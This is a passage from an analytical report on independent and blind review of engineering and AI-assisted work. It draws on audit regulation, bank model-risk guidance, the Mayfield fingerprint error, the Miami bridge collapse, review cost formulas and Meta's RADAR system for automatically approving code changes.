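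In the PCAOB's *Engagement Quality Review*, staff studied the effects of AS 1220 using inspection and enforcement records, outside data and public comments. They call this evidence descriptive. It can show how reviews changed after the standard took effect, but not how many bad audits reviewers prevented. The IAASB's *ISQM 2 Basis for Conclusions* records concerns among audit oversight bodies that quality reviews were not robust enough, which helped prompt the current international standard.

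### The company pays its auditor

Critics of auditing object that the company under audit pays the auditor. An audit firm that reports a serious problem may lose the client, and a quality reviewer paid by the same firm also has an interest in keeping that client. Defenders point to auditor rotation, liability and public inspection as safeguards.

Rotation limits how long a partner can stay with one client. ICAEW notes that it addresses long association and is separate from the quality reviewer's cooling-off period. A new partner has no friendships with the client or past decisions to protect, so rotation reduces the threats from familiarity and self-review. It does little about self-interest, since the firm keeps the client and the fee.

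Liability makes a bad audit costly through lawsuits and regulatory penalties. Regulatory enforcement has weakened in the United States, where PCAOB disciplinary actions fell from 51 to 37 in 2025 and financial penalties halved to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Liability also works slowly, and it can deter only auditors who expect someone to discover the fault.

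Public inspection is the best of the three replies. The client does not choose the inspector, and the law requires the PCAOB to publish a report on each inspection. The PCAOB is funded by a fee on public companies and brokers, so no single company can cut off funding to an inspector it dislikes, but the government can. Canadian Accountant reports that the PCAOB's budget fell by 9% in a year and its staff by about 5%, after an attempt to abolish the board failed.

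Those cuts have raised doubts about the 2025 results. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) asks whether the Big Four improved or the regulator became more lenient. The firms' combined deficiency rate fell from 20% to 8%. If the trend since 2022 had continued, the rate would have been 17%, or 14% if the trend started in 2023. The article puts the probability that chance explains the fall at 1 in 14,000, although this rules out luck only if the inspectors chose comparable audits in both years.

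Audit firms can confidentially challenge draft findings before the PCAOB publishes them. All four firms' reports carried the same date in 2025, but the 2026 dates were spread over nine weeks, with EY's last. This could mean that some firms had challenged their findings, though the article concedes that any explanation is speculative. EY attributes its own result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The inspectors still judged a third of the BDO and Grant Thornton audits deficient, which shows that they had not stopped finding faults but does not dispel the suspicion that they were easier on the largest firms.

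An engineering firm would face the same puzzle if its outside inspector suddenly reported far fewer faults. The firm could solve it more easily than the public can, by including a few known defects in the work it sends the inspector.

### Effective challenge in banks

Banks use mathematical models to price loans and estimate losses, and a faulty model can be very expensive. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve issued SR 11-7, its guidance on checking these models. The guidance relied on *effective challenge*, which is critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. Under the guidance, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

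It is easy to forget that reviewers need influence. The Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators noticed the odd data, but their e-mails did not get the units error fixed. A firm can test for influence by checking what happened after its reviewers objected. If the second reviewer raised 20 serious concerns last year and the operators released all 20 changes unaltered, either most of the concerns were mistaken or the operators usually ignored them.

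The Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The attached *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the principle of effective challenge, which requires challengers to have expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to bring about change. Under the guidance, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on organisational structure.

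IEC 61508, by contrast, grades independence by department and organisation. The banking approach accounts for the fact that a separate department can still do a superficial job. However, rigour is much harder for an outsider to verify than departmental separation, which is visible on an organisation chart. A bank that wanted to do only minimal checking could also defend almost any arrangement as rigorous.

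Two other parts of the guidance apply well to AI-assisted engineering. Banks often buy models whose code and data they cannot see. Under the guidance, they should still validate these models, for example by comparing predictions with actual outcomes. The guidance also advises banks to consider risk in aggregate, because models that share assumptions, data or methods may fail together. The valve firm could keep an inventory of which programs share a prompt, a conversion table or an AI model.

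The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they consider it novel and rapidly evolving, and they leave banks to work out suitable controls for those systems. Even for other models, the guidance is not binding. The OCC is one of the three agencies, and its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) says a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply. The agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, so more specific guidance may follow.

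### Reviewing auditors' own use of AI

Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), published its first guidance on AI in audits in June 2025, emphasising human oversight and documentation, according to AI Directory. In March 2026, it published a second document, on generative and agentic tools. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes this document as the first of its kind from any audit regulator.

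The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) treats human review as one of four protections, along with tool design, testing before release, and staff training. A firm can use less of one if it has more of another. If a tool performs consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it, lighter review may be enough. If auditors write their own prompts, central testing reveals less about the output they will get, so more extensive review may be needed.

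In one of two worked examples, a model summarises the minutes of a company's board meetings. The auditor must still read the minutes, because the hypothetical firm is not confident that current models are consistent enough for a lighter check. The summary helps the auditor focus and may include something a person would miss.

In the other example, a tool scores sales contracts for risk and selects the high scorers for auditors to test. It refers a contract to a person when its confidence is low. Nobody reviews the individual scores otherwise, and the auditor checks only that the overall result fits what the team knows about the company. The firm therefore depends heavily on its earlier tests, which include deliberately ambiguous contracts to check whether the tool refers them to a person. If the tool wrongly scores a contract as low risk with high confidence, nobody may ever read it, although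 other audit procedures could still expose the problem.

The FRC judges the audit as a whole, so it may accept an AI procedure that makes more errors if the overall risk of a wrong audit opinion is still lower than with the alternative. This test is sensible but demanding, because the firm has to know how well its old procedure worked, and many engineering firms have never measured that.

The FRC's guidance advises that reviewers should be competent to spot faults, be aware of automation bias, and in some cases form an independent view. For example, an auditor reviewing an AI-generated list of audit risks might identify the risks himself and compare. The FRC does not say he should do this before seeing the AI's list, but the experiments on cognitive forcing suggest that a firm should at least try that order.

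The FRC is more optimistic about AI reviewers than the research on correlated errors justifies. It suggests that a model can meaningfully review its own output if its instructions give it different priorities. New instructions may well help the model find an omission or a contradiction, but they are less likely to correct a false belief that affects both the original work and the review.

The FRC's human reviewer can also be the person who ran the tool. In the board-minutes example, that auditor can review the tool's summary, provided they understand the company. This strengthens the primary operator's check, and the partner and quality reviewer still review the work afterward. An engineering firm that copied the procedure without those later reviews would have only one tier of review.

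AI tools have not changed who is legally responsible for an audit. *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*, a summary by the international accountancy body ACCA, stresses that the human auditor is always accountable, whatever tool the firm uses.

The FRC made a similar choice about its own work when it used an AI tool to convert the guidance from a PDF to a web page without checking the result. A warning at the top of the page says so and directs readers to the official PDF. This is a reasonable use of light review, as long as people who need the exact wording use the PDF.

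## When blind external evaluation is needed and how it is run

An evaluator can be external or blind without being both. An inspection company that reads the valve firm's calculations before starting its own is external but not blind, because it already knows the firm's answer. A colleague who sizes a vessel before opening the operator's summary is blind to her answer, but he isn't external because he works for the same managers.

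| | Evaluator knows the firm's answer | Evaluator does not know it yet |
|---|---|---|
| Same organisation | A colleague reads the operator's summary, then checks the code | A colleague sizes a vessel himself, then compares |
| Another organisation | An inspector reviews the firm's calculations | An inspector sizes vessels from the client's data, then compares |

External evaluation and blind evaluation protect against different problems. An outsider has less reason to please the firm's managers, and a blind evaluator cannot rely on an answer he hasn't seen. Some of the best evidence on how seeing another person's answer affects evaluators comes from forensic science, because fingerprint and firearm examiners routinely check each other's conclusions.

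### The Mayfield fingerprint

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI. An FBI examiner searched a database of more than 47 million people and concluded that the print belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner verified the match, and the head of the unit agreed.

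According to *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Department of Justice (DOJ) Office of the Inspector General, the Spanish police reported a negative result in April, but the FBI stood by its match and arrested Mayfield on 6 May. A fingerprint expert appointed by the court also agreed with the FBI. On 19 May, the Spanish police identified the print as that of an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield left detention the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification and apologised.

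The first examiner had marked 15 points of resemblance between the Madrid print and Mayfield's. In its *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, the inspector general's office compared those points with Daoud's finger. Ten matched real features, so the two men's fingers were unusually alike. The other five did not exist on Daoud's finger. They were blurred or ambiguous in the Madrid print, and there was no evidence that the examiner had noted them before he saw Mayfield's prints. He seems to have found them in the blur because he had just seen them on Mayfield's finger, which the inspector general called circular reasoning.

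An engineer can make the same mistake. If the client's e-mail says "tons" and the reviewer knows the program reports 1.22 square inches, he may interpret this as short tons because that makes the figures agree.

The database search had made a close resemblance more likely because it looked for the most similar prints. A fingerprint examiner who had investigated 25 to 30 false identifications for a professional body told the inspector general that all but one had involved computer searches. A capable AI model creates a similar hazard because its wrong answers tend to look right.

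It is less clear whether the second examiner went wrong because he knew the first examiner's conclusion. A panel of outside experts thought so, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General did not find enough evidence to conclude this, partly because the second examiner declined an interview and had left no notes. Colleagues said he would not have let another examiner's opinion sway him. The head of the unit, however, admitted that knowing the earlier conclusions had biased his own review. He also said that since 2001 he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier, although his unit had made thousands of identifications.

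The inspector general gave weight to the fact that the court's expert, who had no FBI colleagues to please, made the same mistake. But that expert, though external, was not blind to the FBI's answer, and he later described the moment when his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". His error is evidence against workplace pressure as the explanation, but not against the influence of a known answer.

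### What a blind second look can catch

*Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes a European study of firearm examiners' real cases. The odds that the second examiner disagreed with the first were five times higher when the second did not know the first's conclusion. For example, if informed reviewers disagreed in 2% of cases, blind reviewers would disagree in about 9%. The effect was stronger when the first examiner had higher professional status.

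Nobody knew the true answers in those cases, so the study cannot show how many of the extra disagreements corrected a mistake. Scurich and Albright still argue that laboratories should abandon non-blind verification, because it suggests that two people reached a conclusion independently when they did not. Their recommendation goes a little beyond the evidence. An informed reviewer can still notice a missing page or a wrong unit, but the firm should not count that reviewer's agreement as a second independent result.

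The best data on what blind checking could catch come from a test that the FBI helped run after the Mayfield error. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), Ulery and colleagues gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, drawn from a pool of 744. The researchers knew which pairs came from the same finger. They chose the non-matching pairs from difficult near-misses in searches of the FBI's database, which by then covered more than 58 million people.

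Fingerprint examiners declared a false match in 6 of 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, or about 0.1%. No two examiners made the same false match, and for five of the six, a large majority of the others correctly ruled out a match. A second examiner working blind would therefore probably have caught these errors. The examiners who made them had rated only two of the six comparisons as difficult, so asking for a second opinion only when the first examiner felt unsure would have missed most of the errors.

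False exclusions, in which an examiner wrongly decided that two prints came from different fingers, were much more common. They occurred in 7.5% of comparisons of matching prints, and 85% of examiners made at least one. The researchers estimated that two examiners working separately would both wrongly exclude 0.85% of matching pairs. That rate is higher than it would be if their errors were unrelated, because some pairs are harder than others.

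Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 fingerprint examiners about seven months after their first test, without telling them that they had seen the prints before. The examiners repeated 30% of their own false exclusions, while a different examiner would have confirmed only about 19%. Checking one's own work again after time away therefore catches some errors, but having a different person check it catches more.

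These examiners knew they were taking a test, and most had volunteered. The experiment shows that most individual mistakes are not repeated when someone else does the same work independently. It does not compare blind checking with informed checking, because no examiner saw a colleague's answer. A blind examiner might still have repeated the Mayfield error, because the resemblance was real, but would have had no reason to see the five features that came from Mayfield's finger.

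### Revealing information in stages

The FBI changed its procedures after the case. According to DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), an examiner must now analyse a crime-scene print and record the analysis before looking at any suspect's prints. An examiner who later relies on a new feature must mark it on a second photograph. This is *staged disclosure*, in which the evaluator receives information in a fixed order and commits to a finding before each release. The examiner can still change a finding, but the record will show when he did so and what he had just seen.

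The laboratory also introduced blind verification for the riskiest cases, such as those that depend on a single identified print. A supervisor chooses a verifier from a different team, who is less likely to have overheard discussion of the case. The verifier gets an unmarked photograph instead of a screen image from the database search, because the screen image would reveal that the computer had suggested a match.

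If verifiers received only matches, they would know the expected answer. The FBI therefore also sends them some cases in which the first examiner ruled out a match or reached no conclusion. It had tried to create decoy cases, but found this too difficult and slow. Examiners told the inspector general that they could not guess the first examiner's conclusion from the package they received.

All of this happens inside one laboratory, so it is blind but not external. A firm that cannot afford an outside evaluator can copy most of it.

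### Running the evaluation

A blind evaluation needs a coordinator who holds the withheld information and did not produce the work. At the valve firm, this could be an engineer from another department or someone on the client's staff. If the operator sends the files herself, she may reveal her answer in the covering note.

1. **Freeze the work.** The coordinator stores one version of the program, its specification and its results, and records a digital fingerprint of each file so that anyone can detect a later change. If the firm changes the program during the evaluation, the evaluator's findings apply only to the old version.
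2. **Choose what to withhold.** The coordinator lists each item, the reason for withholding it and the point at which the evaluator will receive it. He also removes clues from file names, comments and document properties.
3. **Let the evaluator derive a result.** She gets the client's original request and the physical data, and works out the relief areas with her own method. She records her answers, assumptions and doubts, and dates the record.
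4. **Compare.** The coordinator applies a rule that both sides agreed beforehand, such as investigating any difference above 2%. If they choose the tolerance after seeing the figures, they may choose one that makes the difference acceptable.
5. **Reveal.** The evaluator now receives the program's answers, then the code and tests, and finally the operator's notes. She can add findings at each stage but cannot edit her earlier ones.
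6. **Resolve.** The two sides trace each difference to its cause. They record who changed position and why, and send anything they cannot settle to someone new.

The way disagreements are resolved can undo the benefit of the other steps. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General worried that one examiner might be "talked into" agreeing with the other, and recommended sending disputes to new examiners. The FBI still has the two examiners exchange notes and discuss their differences first, but it now documents every disagreement and gives any resulting match another blind verification. Engineers will usually want the discussion, because they can often find out which calculation is wrong. The FBI's extra check makes sense when they can't and one engineer has just given in to the other.

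The table gives a reasonable starting point for deciding what to withhold.

| Information | Why withhold it at first | When to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected answer | The evaluator may read unclear data in a way that fits | After she records her own result |
| Earlier verdicts and test results | She may expect to agree | After the comparison |
| Author's name and rank | She may defer to a senior engineer | After the comparison, if she needs to ask questions |
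| Whether an AI model produced the work | She may mark it down, or trust a model she uses herself | After her first result, before she examines the code |

Before the evaluation ends, the evaluator should learn that AI helped produce the work. If one model wrote both the code and the tests, knowing this gives her good reason to distrust the tests. The client and any regulator may also need to know how the firm produced the work.

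### Testing the evaluator with planted defects

The coordinator can use planted defects to test an outside evaluator, just as with a second reviewer. Suppose the coordinator sends the inspection company 20 versions of small calculation programs, eight with a known serious defect and 12 without. The inspectors find six of the eight defects and wrongly reject one sound program. Their catch rate is 75%, and their false-alarm rate is about 8%.

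Eight defects are too few for a precise figure. The result is compatible with a true catch rate from about 35% to 97%. If the inspectors found 60 of 80 defects, the range would narrow to about 64% to 84%. Most firms would need to combine results from several evaluations to reach 80 planted defects.

The sound programs matter as much as the defective ones. If every package contains a fault, the inspectors will keep looking until they find one, and the firm will overestimate how well they inspect ordinary work.

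Forensic laboratories have learned that such a test can easily mislead. Scurich and Albright examined tests sold by Collaborative Testing Services, on which firearm examiners usually have error rates of 1% or less. The company's president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make its tests easier. In a 2023 test, none of the four bullets in question came from the reference gun. One was easy to rule out, but 19% of examiners' answers on the other three were false matches. Some examiners had assumed that at least one bullet had to match.

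About half of the answers on those three bullets were "inconclusive", and the company scored these as correct because they were the most common response. Excluding them would raise the false-match rate above a third. An engineering firm should decide in advance how to score "I can't tell", because an evaluator who gives that answer on every hard case raises no false alarms on those cases but also catches no defects.

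The bullets also differed from one test kit to another. One laboratory bought two kits and judged that only one was clear enough for a firm conclusion. Software firms can avoid this problem by giving every evaluator an identical copy. Scurich and Albright recommend including items of varying difficulty, so that the test distinguishes good examiners from merely adequate ones. For the valve firm, that means planting some defects as subtle as the short ton and some that crash the program. The coordinator must keep a list of the planted defects and make sure none reaches a client.

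### What blinding costs

Blinding makes the evaluator repeat work already done and stops her from asking the person who knows it best. If the operator is worried about one unusual fluid, the evaluator may spend two days on the ordinary ones before she finds out. With staged disclosure, she eventually gets this information, but the delay still costs money.

Withholding information about the plant can make a blind evaluation worse. To judge which events might overpressure a vessel, for example, an evaluator needs to know how the plant starts up, what else connects to the vessel and what has gone wrong there before. A useful rule is to give the evaluator all the information about the plant at the start and withhold other people's conclusions about it.

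It can be hard to tell which context matters, even afterwards, because context can look decisive once people know the answer. Two FBI managers maintained that seeing the bag in Madrid would have prevented the Mayfield error. They argued that the position of the prints showed that one hand had made several of them in a single grasp, which would have ruled Mayfield out. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General was not persuaded. The Spanish police had concluded that the prints came from a single grasp only after they matched them to Daoud, and several other explanations fitted the photographs.

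Blinding can also fail without anyone noticing. An evaluator in a small field may recognise the author's style, or she may guess from tidy comments that an AI model wrote the code. To check for this, the coordinator can ask her at the end what she thinks the firm's answer was and who produced the work. If evaluators usually guess correctly, the firm should not describe the process as blind.

### Blind judgements of AI-made work

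AI researchers use blind expert review to test whether a model's output is as good as it looks. For *GDPval*, published in 2025, OpenAI asked professionals in 44 occupations to compare AI-made work with an experienced person's work on the same task, without knowing which was which. They judged the best model's work to be as good or better in just under half of the comparisons. That model is now well over a year old, so the score is out of date, but the method is still good. A firm could ask an outside engineer to judge a mix of AI-assisted and conventional calculations without knowing which are which.

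METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a similar test of code in 2026. It asked maintainers of open-source projects to judge AI-written changes that had already passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests. The maintainers would have accepted only about half of them. They also rejected some human-written changes that their projects had accepted, and METR adjusted for this inconsistency. Without those human-written changes, METR could not have told how much of the rejection rate came from strict or erratic judges.

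Both exercises evaluated models, not individual pieces of work that someone was about to use, but they show why a firm might want blind expert review even when every automatic test passes. A maintainer can reject a change because it solves the problem in a way that will cause trouble later, and the benchmark's tests do not measure that later trouble.

AI models can also act as blind evaluators. *Engineering Verification Through Independent Reasoning* (Nyarfadi, 2026) describes a software project in which several AI systems analysed the same problem separately before anyone compared their conclusions. The paper has no controlled comparison, so it cannot show that this catches more defects.

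### An outside approval of an AI-made design

*Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that connects a language model to engineering software. The system designed a floating foundation for a 20-megawatt offshore wind turbine, and the design passed an outside engineering review. The foundation uses 8.1% less steel per megawatt than an existing design that more than 200 people had worked on for two years.

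The team submitted the design to the China Classification Society, which checks ships and offshore structures against technical rules. An expert panel sent back three rounds of questions:

- The first concerned the overall design rationale and stability.
- The second concerned strength, fatigue and compliance with the codes.
- The third concerned the moorings and how the design would perform in extreme conditions.

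After the team answered the questions and refined the design, the society granted *approval in principle*. This means the concept meets the relevant rules and can proceed to detailed design. The approval does not cover the detailed design, fabrication or final approval.

The review was external and had some depth, but it was not blind. The panel worked from the applicants' own drawings and calculation reports, so it knew their answers from the start. It also proposed improvements, so it helped shape the design it approved. Yu and colleagues wanted the AI's role to be open and planned to withdraw if the certificate would obscure it. That was a good reason not to hide the design's origin permanently, but the panel could still have estimated, say, the peak mooring loads from the site data alone before seeing the applicants' calculations.

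An informed review may be adequate for a concept, but it is much weaker support for the paper's claim that its scoring threshold predicts professional judgement. The system's automated reviewer scores each design for capacity, steel use, cost, ease of construction and fatigue life, and stops the search when a design scores at least 85 out of 100. Yu and colleagues submitted only their highest-scoring design, which had 91 points, and present its approval as proof that the threshold works.

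One success cannot show that, because a design with 70 points might also have passed and another with 91 might have failed. The score does not measure stability or moorings, which the panel asked about, although other parts of the system check the structure against engineering limits. To test the threshold, the team would need to submit several designs that scored above and below it, without telling the panel the scores. Cost makes this difficult, since the paper gives the expense of submitting every design as the reason for building the automated reviewer.

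### How an outside review failed in Miami

On 15 March 2018, a partly built footbridge at Florida International University fell onto a busy road in Miami, killing six people and injuring ten. The NTSB's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019) traces the collapse to the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers. FIGG had underestimated the load on a joint where two truss members met the deck and overestimated the joint's strength.

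Florida's transportation department required an independent review of the design by a separate firm, using different software. FIGG had planned to use another of its own offices until the department objected in June 2016. FIGG then asked outside firms for bids. Louis Berger, an engineering company, bid $110,000 and warned that a lower fee might mean less effort. Two competitors bid $85,000 and $63,000. FIGG told Louis Berger that the scope would stay the same but the fee would be $61,000. Louis Berger accepted and cut its schedule from ten weeks to seven.

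The scope of the review narrowed in practice without any formal change. Louis Berger modelled the finished bridge as a single structure and calculated the forces in its members, but did not analyse the joints or the stages of construction. Its engineer told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints, but that the budget and time for this "was not agreed upon with the designer". The company still signed and sealed letters certifying that the plans complied with the requirements.

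Louis Berger was not qualified for the job either. In 2013, the state had turned down its application to work on complex concrete bridges because its engineers lacked the required experience. The state's website listed the firm as qualified because of a technical error. Louis Berger told FIGG it was qualified, FIGG did not ask for the official letter, and the state did not check its own records when the signed certificates arrived.

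The NTSB named the inadequate review as a contributing cause of the collapse. The reviewer was external and used separate software, which would have satisfied many definitions of independence. Blinding would not have helped the reviewer find an error in a joint that was missing from the model. The reviewer's budget, time and competence mattered more.

A client can use the contract to guard against several of these failures. The client, rather than the designer, can choose the evaluator and set the fee. The contract can list the parts and conditions that the evaluator must analyse, and the final certificate can list anything left out. If Louis Berger's certificate had stated "joints not analysed; construction stages not analysed", someone at the university or the state might have asked why. The client should also confirm the evaluator's qualifications with whoever grants them.

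The approval also needs to lapse when the work changes. After large cracks appeared in the bridge, FIGG decided to retighten steel rods in one of the damaged members, and the bridge collapsed during that work. FIGG considered the retightening a return to an earlier condition, but the NTSB concluded that it was a change to the design and should have had its own independent review.

### When this tier is justified

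The most obvious reason to pay for a blind external evaluation is that a mistake could cause severe or irreversible harm, such as a burst pressure vessel, rather than a problem the firm can fix later, such as a badly formatted report.

Whether work needs blind external evaluation depends both on the possible harm and on whether an easy, decisive test exists. Comparing one tonne with 1,000 kilograms exposes the valve program's fault, so an outside evaluator would add little. No such test can show that a list of overpressure events is complete, so the review depends on judgement, and seeing an existing answer distorts that kind of review most. For a new plant with dangerous fluids, the valve firm could ask an outside engineer to write her own list before she sees the firm's.

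The case for blind external evaluation is stronger when the person paying for the work has a stake in the result. A manager who has promised a delivery date, or a company that sells the AI tool, may sincerely believe the work is sound and still choose a reviewer who is likely to agree, so using an external evaluator matters most in these cases.

A firm should also use blind external evaluation when it first tries a new AI model or applies a familiar one to a new kind of calculation. Without a record of past failures, its own reviewers may not yet know what to look for. After several evaluations, the firm may have enough evidence to use a lighter check, but one clean result, like the single approval of the wind-turbine foundation, is not enough.

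A firm should seek blind external evaluation when it makes a claim about its own review system, such as "our AI reviewer catches 90% of serious defects" or "these changes no longer need a second reviewer". The staff who built the system may share its blind spots, and a wrong claim affects all the later work that the system lets through. The evaluator should receive an unlabeled mix of accepted and rejected work, some of it with planted defects.

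An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large developers of the most advanced AI models to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Those audits concern the developers, so an engineering firm using an audited company's model must still arrange its own checks on each calculation.

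## Setting the level of review by risk before work begins

The valve firm cannot send 1,000 changes a month to an outside engineer, and it may not be able to give all of them a careful second review. If it decides how much review each change needs only after the work is finished, an operator who wants to move on will tend to judge her change minor. It is better for the firm to set a rule in advance, based on what could go wrong and how much time and money another check would take.

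### When another reviewer is worth the money

Another review pays for itself when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Here *p* is the chance that the work still contains a serious defect, *d* is the chance that the next reviewer finds it given that the earlier ones missed it, *L* is the loss if the defect escapes, and *c* is the cost of the review. The review reduces the expected loss from *p* × *L* to *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, a saving of *p* × *d* × *L*, so it is worth doing if that saving exceeds *c*.

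After the operators' own checks, 12 of the valve firm's 1,000 changes are still defective, so *p* is 0.012. Suppose a second review costs $150 and the reviewer finds 60% of the remaining defects, so *d* is 0.6. The review then pays for itself if an escaped defect would cost more than about $20,800. If shared error cuts *d* to 0.3, the break-even loss doubles to about $41,700.

The firm could respond by reviewing fewer changes, but it may do better to pay for a different check. Suppose a separate calculation costs $250 and brings *d* back up to 0.6. The calculation is worth its cost when the potential loss exceeds about $34,700, and it saves more than the $150 review whenever the stakes are high enough to justify that review.

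*L* is an average over all possible outcomes, including the likely one in which nothing happens. Suppose using the faulty tonne gives each vessel a 1 in 10,000 chance of bursting, and a burst costs $50 million. For a calculation that covers one vessel, *L* is $5,000, which is too low to justify a $150 second review. For a program that will size 20 vessels, *L* is $100,000, which is high enough to justify it. A reusable tool should therefore be checked more thoroughly than a single job for the same mistake.

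The formula also applies to outside evaluation. For example, an inspection might cost $5,000 and find half of the remaining errors. If the second reviewer has caught 60% of the errors the operators missed, the inspection is worth paying for when the potential loss exceeds about $2.1 million. If he has caught only 30%, that threshold falls to $1.2 million, so a firm with weak internal review has more reason to hire an outside evaluator.

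The rule requires engineers to put a price on a death, which many would rather not do. Structural codes avoid this problem by sorting buildings into consequence classes. The rule also treats a tiny chance of a ruinous loss the same as a frequent small loss with equal expected cost, although a small firm would not survive the ruinous one. And nobody knows *p* or *d* for a change that doesn't exist yet. But *L* can range from $100 for a misspelt label to $50 million for a burst vessel, and *p* and *d* probably vary much less, so a rough idea of the consequences will often be enough to set the level of review.

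### More changes than people can read

Software companies have been the first to have to work out how to match review to risk, because their volume of changes has grown fastest. Adams and colleagues report that at Meta, the number of significant lines of code in the average change made by a person grew by 105.9% in a year, while the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Together, these increases suggest about three times as much code per developer. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the growth to AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

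Anthropic's code output has grown even faster. In March 2026, the company reported that code per engineer had risen 200% in a year. Anthropic (2026) later reported merging about 2,500 changes a day into its main codebase in May and more than 30,000 a day in September. That comparison slightly overstates the growth, because the September figure looks more like a peak than an average. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, describes the company's chart, which showed about 17,000 changes a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on the 9th.

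Even so, if people spent five minutes on each of 30,000 changes, the reading alone would occupy more than 300 of them full time.

### How Meta's RADAR sorts changes

In May 2026, Adams and colleagues described Meta's RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review; a *diff* is a proposed change). The system approves some changes without human review and sends the rest to human reviewers. To be approved automatically, a change must pass several filters in turn.

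The first filter checks where a change came from. Some changes come from fixed scripts that make the same mechanical edit in many places, such as replacing an old function name. A person vets the script once, and RADAR then accepts its output without examining each change. If a script uses a language model, its output can vary, so every change goes through the remaining filters. Meta also has an AI tool that works from *runbooks*, prepared prompts for one kind of job, such as removing unused code. Each runbook needs its own clean record before its changes can skip human review, and Meta caps how many it can merge in a day.

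For code written by people, RADAR checks the author's role and experience and whether a team is on call for the code. It excludes open-source code, code that falls under financial-reporting law, and anything a reviewer has already rejected.

Next, a machine-learning model assigns risk scores that rank changes by how likely they are to cause harm, mainly a *production incident* (a failure in the live service). In an example from Adams and colleagues, a setting that flags 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents, so a flagged change is 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one.

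If the valve firm had a score that sorted its defects equally well, *p* would be 7.2% for flagged changes and about 0.5% for the rest. With *d* at 0.3, a $150 review would pay for itself if a defect would cause a loss of more than about $6,900 for flagged changes and $94,000 for unflagged ones. However, 40% of the defects would still be in the unflagged changes.

A language model then reads the change itself. It must classify every part as a safe type of edit, such as formatting, extra logging or new tests, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of a bug, a security weakness or a substantial restructuring sends the change to a person. The inclusion of new tests should worry an engineering firm, because in the valve program a new test that checked for 2,000 pounds to the tonne helped the defect go undetected.

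| Source of the change | Risk scores that qualify | Does AI read each change? | Human review if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | No limit | No | None, after a person has vetted the script |
| Runbook with a strong record | Safest 50% | Yes | None |
| Other runbooks and AI tools | Safest 20% | Yes | None |
| A person | Safest 5% | Yes | After merging, or none |

These are typical settings, but each part of Meta can choose its own. One part has effectively switched off the risk score for automated changes and relies on the AI reader.

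In the last column, an automated change that passes must wait for a set time, during which a person can still reject it. A person whose change passes can merge it straight away and have a colleague review it afterwards. RADAR then applies stricter criteria and waives the later review if the change meets them. Authors can always choose to wait for a human reviewer instead.

Deferred review works for a website because a colleague who finds a bug on Tuesday can undo Monday's change. It would work for the valve firm only if no client could use the new version before it was reviewed.

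### What RADAR's results show

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Their *revert* rate, the share that engineers later undid, was a third of the rate for other changes, and their rate of production incidents was a fiftieth of that for other changes.

These are good results for a system this size, but they do not show that human review adds nothing. RADAR picks changes that look safe, so they would have caused fewer incidents than the rest under any kind of review. Suppose the selected changes cause one incident per 100,000 and the others cause 50. Human review might have halved the first figure or had no effect on it, and the gap would be large either way. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random and that the comparison is not causal.

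A smaller problem is that the denominator for these rates includes every change RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it did not merge. If all the incidents came from merged changes, the rate for those changes would be about 1/31 of the normal rate instead of 1/50, which is still very low.

A footnote in the paper may be better evidence than the headline ratio. It reports that experts examined the incidents by hand and that none were "deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". This seems to mean that a reviewer would not have caught them. If so, *d* was close to zero for those defects, and human review of them would have been wasted. However, the company's own staff made this judgement in hindsight, which can mislead in either direction.

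Meta also relaxed its risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues report that safety held steady and that RADAR now approves about 60% of eligible changes. They do not give the earlier approval rate. They also report revert and incident rates only for the whole period, so readers cannot tell whether either rate rose after Meta relaxed the limit.

Meta could settle the question by sending a random sample of eligible changes to human reviewers as well. The valve firm could do that with a few dozen changes a month.

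### No person, one person or two

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for writing software with AI, and Claude writes about 90% of the tool's own code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), written with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, describes how the team checks that code. The team aims to merge most changes with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without any rise in reverts or incidents.

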